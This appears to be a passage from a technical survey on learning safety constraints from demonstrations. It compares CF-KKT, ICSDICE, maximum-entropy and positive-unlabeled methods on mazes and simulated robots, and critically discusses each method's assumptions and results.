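No published experiment appears to compare the two families' basic methods, the greedy maximum-entropy algorithm and the sampling or KKT program, on the same demonstrations. A fair test would be hard to set up because the methods require different information in advance and produce different kinds of answers. The closest comparisons involve later methods, some of which use ideas from both families.

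Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive direct comparison. They test optimality-based learning against offline ICRL and then combine ideas from both. One of them, Glen Chou, was the first author of the optimality-based papers from 2018 to 2021, so the group knows that approach better than ICRL.

### The main baseline, ICSDICE

Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) introduced ICSDICE in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*. ICSDICE learns from two fixed sets of recordings, one of an expert who obeys the constraint and one of weaker policies that may break it.

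The method works with how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. This *occupancy measure* is

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The policy's expected reward is proportional to $\sum\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, where $\rho(s,a)$ is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, so searching for better behaviour is a fairly simple optimisation problem. ICSDICE looks for a *superior distribution*, a set of visit frequencies that the dynamics allow and that earns more reward than the expert. States that the superior distribution includes but the expert avoids are probably forbidden. The method also favours sparse constraints so that they transfer better to other tasks.

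Suppose the second set of recordings contains ten trips by other van drivers: three over the bridge at 10 minutes, four by the ring road at 14 and three by the country lane at 22. They average 15.2 minutes, which is slower than the expert's 14. But if the learner counts each bridge trip twice and ignores the lane trips, the average falls to 11.6 minutes, and the learner can identify the bridge as the reason. If none of the ten drivers had crossed the bridge, no reweighting could have revealed the constraint.

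Zhang and colleagues point out that this resembles Chou and colleagues' 2018 method, which also searched for behaviour better than the expert's. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists ICSDICE separately from the maximum-entropy methods, and *DexDICE* (2026) groups it with other methods that optimise over visit frequencies. A method that outperforms ICSDICE therefore does not provide evidence against the maximum-entropy likelihood by doing so.

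### How CF-KKT works

Zhang and colleagues call their combined method Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT). A neural network $\hat c(s,a)$ represents the constraint and gives positive scores to unsafe states and actions. Given the demonstrations and a formula for the reward, the learner trains a second network $\hat f$ on the demonstrated transitions to predict the next state. It then trains $\hat c$ with two losses.

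The first loss applies to the demonstrated steps:

$$\bigl\|-\nabla r+\lambda\nabla\hat c+\nu^\top\nabla\hat f\,\bigr\|^2+10\max(\hat c,0)^2+0.01(\lambda\hat c)^2+0.1\,|\hat c|.$$

The first three terms penalise errors in stationarity, primal feasibility and complementary slackness. The last term keeps the scores of demonstrated states near zero, which prevents the network from scoring them all as safe by a wide margin. The method sets the constraint's multiplier to $\lambda=100\,\sigma(\hat c)$ rather than solving for it. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $\hat c=0$, so the multiplier is 50 on the boundary and close to zero well inside the safe set.

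In the one-variable problem, a demonstrator with cost $(x-3)^2$ stops at $x=1$, where the slope of the cost is −4. If $\hat c(1)=0$, stationarity requires

$$-4+50\,\hat c'(1)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\hat c'(1)=0.08.$$

The network learns that 1 lies on a boundary and that the values just above it are unsafe. It doesn't learn whether 2 or 2.5 is safe, because a flexible network can represent a function that curves in any way beyond the demonstrated point.

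This loss only approximates the KKT conditions. Each state in a trajectory is the result of one action and the starting point for the next, and the full conditions balance both effects. CF-KKT treats each step separately and drops the link to the previous one. The full conditions work in the integer program, but not yet with a neural constraint. When Zhang and colleagues tried to train one with them, the loss became infinite or undefined on two robot tasks, and reward collapsed on the others.

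The second loss supplies the missing information about places the demonstrator did not go:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Change the actions at random and use $\hat f$ to predict where they would lead. Do this 64 times.
3. Score each of these *counterfactual* rollouts by its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward that would follow. Score the demonstrated actions in the same way.
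4. Keep the rollouts that score higher than the demonstrated actions, and train $\hat c$ until its average along each one is clearly positive.

This uses the same idea as hit-and-run sampling, but with learned dynamics instead of known ones. Nobody has to carry out the rollouts, so the learner gets examples of constraint violations without any actually happening.

The justification is Zhang and colleagues' lemma about short stretches of a trajectory, which scores $H$ changed actions by

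$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H V^\star(s_H),$$

where $V^\star(s)$ is the highest reward that an agent can still earn from state $s$ while obeying the constraint. If the total is higher than for the demonstrated actions, at least one of the changed steps breaks the constraint.

The lemma requires a globally optimal demonstrator, the true dynamics and the exact $V^\star$. The KKT conditions require only local optimality, so the two halves of CF-KKT rest on different assumptions. Like unsafe-trajectory sampling, CF-KKT can mark permitted space as unsafe if the demonstrator overlooked a better route. The lemma also guarantees only one unsafe step per rollout, but the loss raises the average score over all steps.

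Zhang and colleagues checked the rollouts against the true constraints in five robot tasks. Across the tasks, 92–100% of the retained rollouts contained a violation, and 75–100% of their states were unsafe. But the random changes to the actions were large, with a standard deviation of 2. Actions could range only from −1 to 1, so more than 60% of the altered values ended up at a limit. Such violent movements might exceed a joint speed limit whether or not they improve the reward. Zhang and colleagues compared the retained rollouts with recordings of weaker policies, but not with the rollouts that the reward test rejected, so it is unclear how much of the precision comes from the test.

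### Results with a known constraint shape

The first comparison was between ICSDICE and the integer program with learned dynamics, and did not include CF-KKT. The true limit was −3, and the integer program estimated it as −2.98 for the half-cheetah and −2.05 for the ant. ICSDICE had to estimate the same limit and also received recordings of weaker policies.

ICSDICE estimated the limit at −1.23 for the half-cheetah, which would forbid more than half of the permitted space behind the start, and at −3.99 for the ant. The two methods' errors on the ant are almost equal in size, but the integer program's estimate forbids safe positions, while the ICSDICE estimate lets the ant go nearly a full unit past the limit.

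The integer program must allow every demonstrated position, so the ant in that demonstration cannot have gone further back than −2.05 and may never have come near the true limit. For a simulated swimmer avoiding a round obstacle, the program's estimate implied a radius of 0.22, while the true radius was 0.20. Zhang and colleagues report no ICSDICE estimate for the swimmer or the quadcopter, so the direct comparison consists of one clear win and one near tie.

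### Results in mazes

The next tests used four flat mazes with unsafe regions of unknown shape and an agent with momentum. All methods received about 30,000 expert transitions, and ICSDICE also received 7,000 from a data set that could contain violations. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, as a share of the area that the two cover together. They then used an ordinary path planner to find routes through each learned map:

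| Maze | Overlap, ICSDICE | Overlap, CF-KKT | Violations, true map | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.28 | 0.59 | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 0.40 | 0.70 | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

The violation columns give the share of time steps spent in the unsafe region. Even a planner with the true map had some violations, because the agent clipped corners. The average overlap was 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. In the Wide maze, the agent reached the goal from an average of 17.7 of 20 starts with CF-KKT and 18.3 with ICSDICE. In Zigzag, the averages were 18.7 and 17.3, so the lower violation rates there were not due to the agent staying put.

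These are the strongest results for the combined method, because they compare the learned constraints themselves and the planner needs no recordings of unsafe behaviour. But they do not test whether each method puts its boundary in the right place. The overlap measure counted the highest-scoring 15% of the map as unsafe for every method, so the region's size was fixed in advance. The demonstrations also suited the combined method, because a shortest-path planner generated them.

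### Results on simulated robots

For the five robot tasks, the constraint learner in CF-KKT received about 50,000 expert transitions. ICSDICE received the same transitions and 200,000 more from weaker policies. The table gives the average number of violating steps in a 1,000-step run, with the standard deviation over ten repetitions:

| Task | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
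| Ant | forward speed ≤ 0.5 | 87.5 ± 117.0 | 2.8 ± 0.9 | 97% |
| Ant | total speed of four joints ≤ 1 | 82.3 ± 56.1 | 15.3 ± 4.2 | 81% |
| Hopper | foot angle within ±0.3 | 110.6 ± 26.6 | 17.6 ± 21.2 | 84% |
| Half-cheetah | position ≥ −3 | 83.0 ± 58.9 | 54.3 ± 48.9 | 35% |
| Walker | forward speed ≤ 1 | 170.1 ± 106.9 | 74.3 ± 56.3 | 56% |

CF-KKT also earned more reward on the hopper and on the ant with limited joint speeds. On the other tasks, it was safer but earned somewhat less reward. For the ant with a speed limit, the reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130.

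The half-cheetah result is weak. The difference of 29 steps has a standard error of about 24, so it could be due to chance. The difference also disappears under other settings. CF-KKT had 80.2 violations with rollouts of 48 steps instead of 24, and 84.6 when it kept the top quarter of rollouts. The default settings gave the fewest violations on all five tasks, so tuning may explain part of the advantage. On the other four tasks, though, CF-KKT stayed well ahead of ICSDICE under both alternatives.

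CF-KKT saves data only in learning the constraint, which it does from safe demonstrations alone. To match the procedure for ICSDICE, Zhang and colleagues still used recordings of the weaker policies to train the robot's final policy, after removing transitions that violated the learned constraint. Someone with only safe demonstrations would have to obtain the policy in another way.

### What each half contributes

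Zhang and colleagues also trained the constraint with parts of the method removed. They measured how well its scores ranked unsafe states above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also compared the share of the weaker policies' transitions that it permitted with the share that were truly safe. These are averages over the five robot tasks:

| Training signal | Ranking score | Error in the permitted share |
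|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals only | 0.78 | 53 points |
| KKT loss only | 0.56 | 23 points |
| Both, without the stationarity and slackness terms | 0.65 | 46 points |
| Full CF-KKT | 0.75 | 12 points |

With counterfactuals alone, the network ranked states well but forbade every transition on every task. Policies trained with that constraint earned far less reward than those from the full method. The half-cheetah and the walker had no violations, but only because they hardly moved. With the KKT loss alone, the network permitted too many transitions on every task except the half-cheetah. Its ranking scored 0.98 on the half-cheetah but was close to chance or worse on the other four tasks.

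The counterfactuals therefore show which states are worse than others, and the KKT loss helps to place the boundary. The version in the third row of the table also learned that the demonstrated states were safe, yet it still forbade far too much, so the optimality conditions must add information that safe examples alone do not provide.

The KKT loss depends on the slope of the reward, while ICSDICE uses recorded reward values instead. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward formula with a network trained to predict those values, violations rose to 89 on the ant with limited joint speeds and 134 on the half-cheetah, both higher than with ICSDICE. Training the network to match the slopes as well reduced violations to 67 and 51, but this requires the true slopes, which would not be available if the reward were unknown.

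### Tests against the maximum-entropy method

Zhang and colleagues compared the KKT loss, without counterfactuals, with the neural maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues on one task, the half-cheetah with a position limit. The KKT method learned only from the demonstrations, while the other methods could also train in the simulator. The KKT method still led to fewer violations and more permitted reward than the maximum-entropy method and the plain classifier, and did about as well as the GAIL-style penalty.

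This comparison is the closest to a direct test of the two families, but it covers only one task. The half-cheetah is also the only robot on which the KKT loss alone ranked states well, so the result may not hold for the other robots.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, tested a different hybrid against the maximum-entropy method. Their method alternates between training a policy and updating a neural constraint, as ICRL does. As in unsafe-trajectory sampling, it keeps only the policy's trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstration, with an allowance for imperfect demonstrators. Some states on those trajectories may be safe, so the method labels as unsafe only the ones that are far from every demonstrated state. It then trains a classifier on these states, the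 unsafe examples from earlier rounds, and the demonstrations.

In one test, the hybrid and the maximum-entropy method each inferred limits on a robot arm's speed in three directions from 30 demonstrations. The overlap between the inferred and true unsafe sets was 0.87 for the hybrid and 0.77 for the maximum-entropy method. The hybrid's policy broke the limits in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the maximum-entropy policy. The hybrid also did better at avoiding obstacles in two and three dimensions, although in three dimensions only about 48% of the space it forbade was unsafe.

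The hybrid's results depend heavily on how far a state must be from the demonstrations before the learner labels it unsafe. Peng and Billard set this distance by hand. In the obstacle tasks, it roughly reflects how closely the demonstrator passes the obstacle, which a user may not know. They did not compare the hybrid with an integer program or a KKT method.

Peng and Billard's earlier paper, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), casts doubt on how researchers usually compare these methods. They reran Anwar and colleagues' code on the half-cheetah task, where the maximum-entropy method had earned much more reward than a plain classifier, and found that the two learned constraints overlapped equally well with the true one.

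The difference came from the policy training. The classifier gave a score of about 0.5 to states that both the expert and the policy visited, so the policy kept receiving small penalties for safe behaviour. Because the violation budget was zero, the penalty multiplier kept rising and discouraged the robot from moving. When Peng and Billard penalised the policy only for scores below 0.2, the classifier's reward rose to match the maximum-entropy method's.

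The same problem could affect the robot results for CF-KKT and ICSDICE, because those results are counts of violations by trained policies. Zhang and colleagues used the same training procedure for both, which makes the comparison fairer, but a procedure can still suit one learned constraint better than another. Only their maze tests directly compare the shapes of the constraints that the two methods learned.
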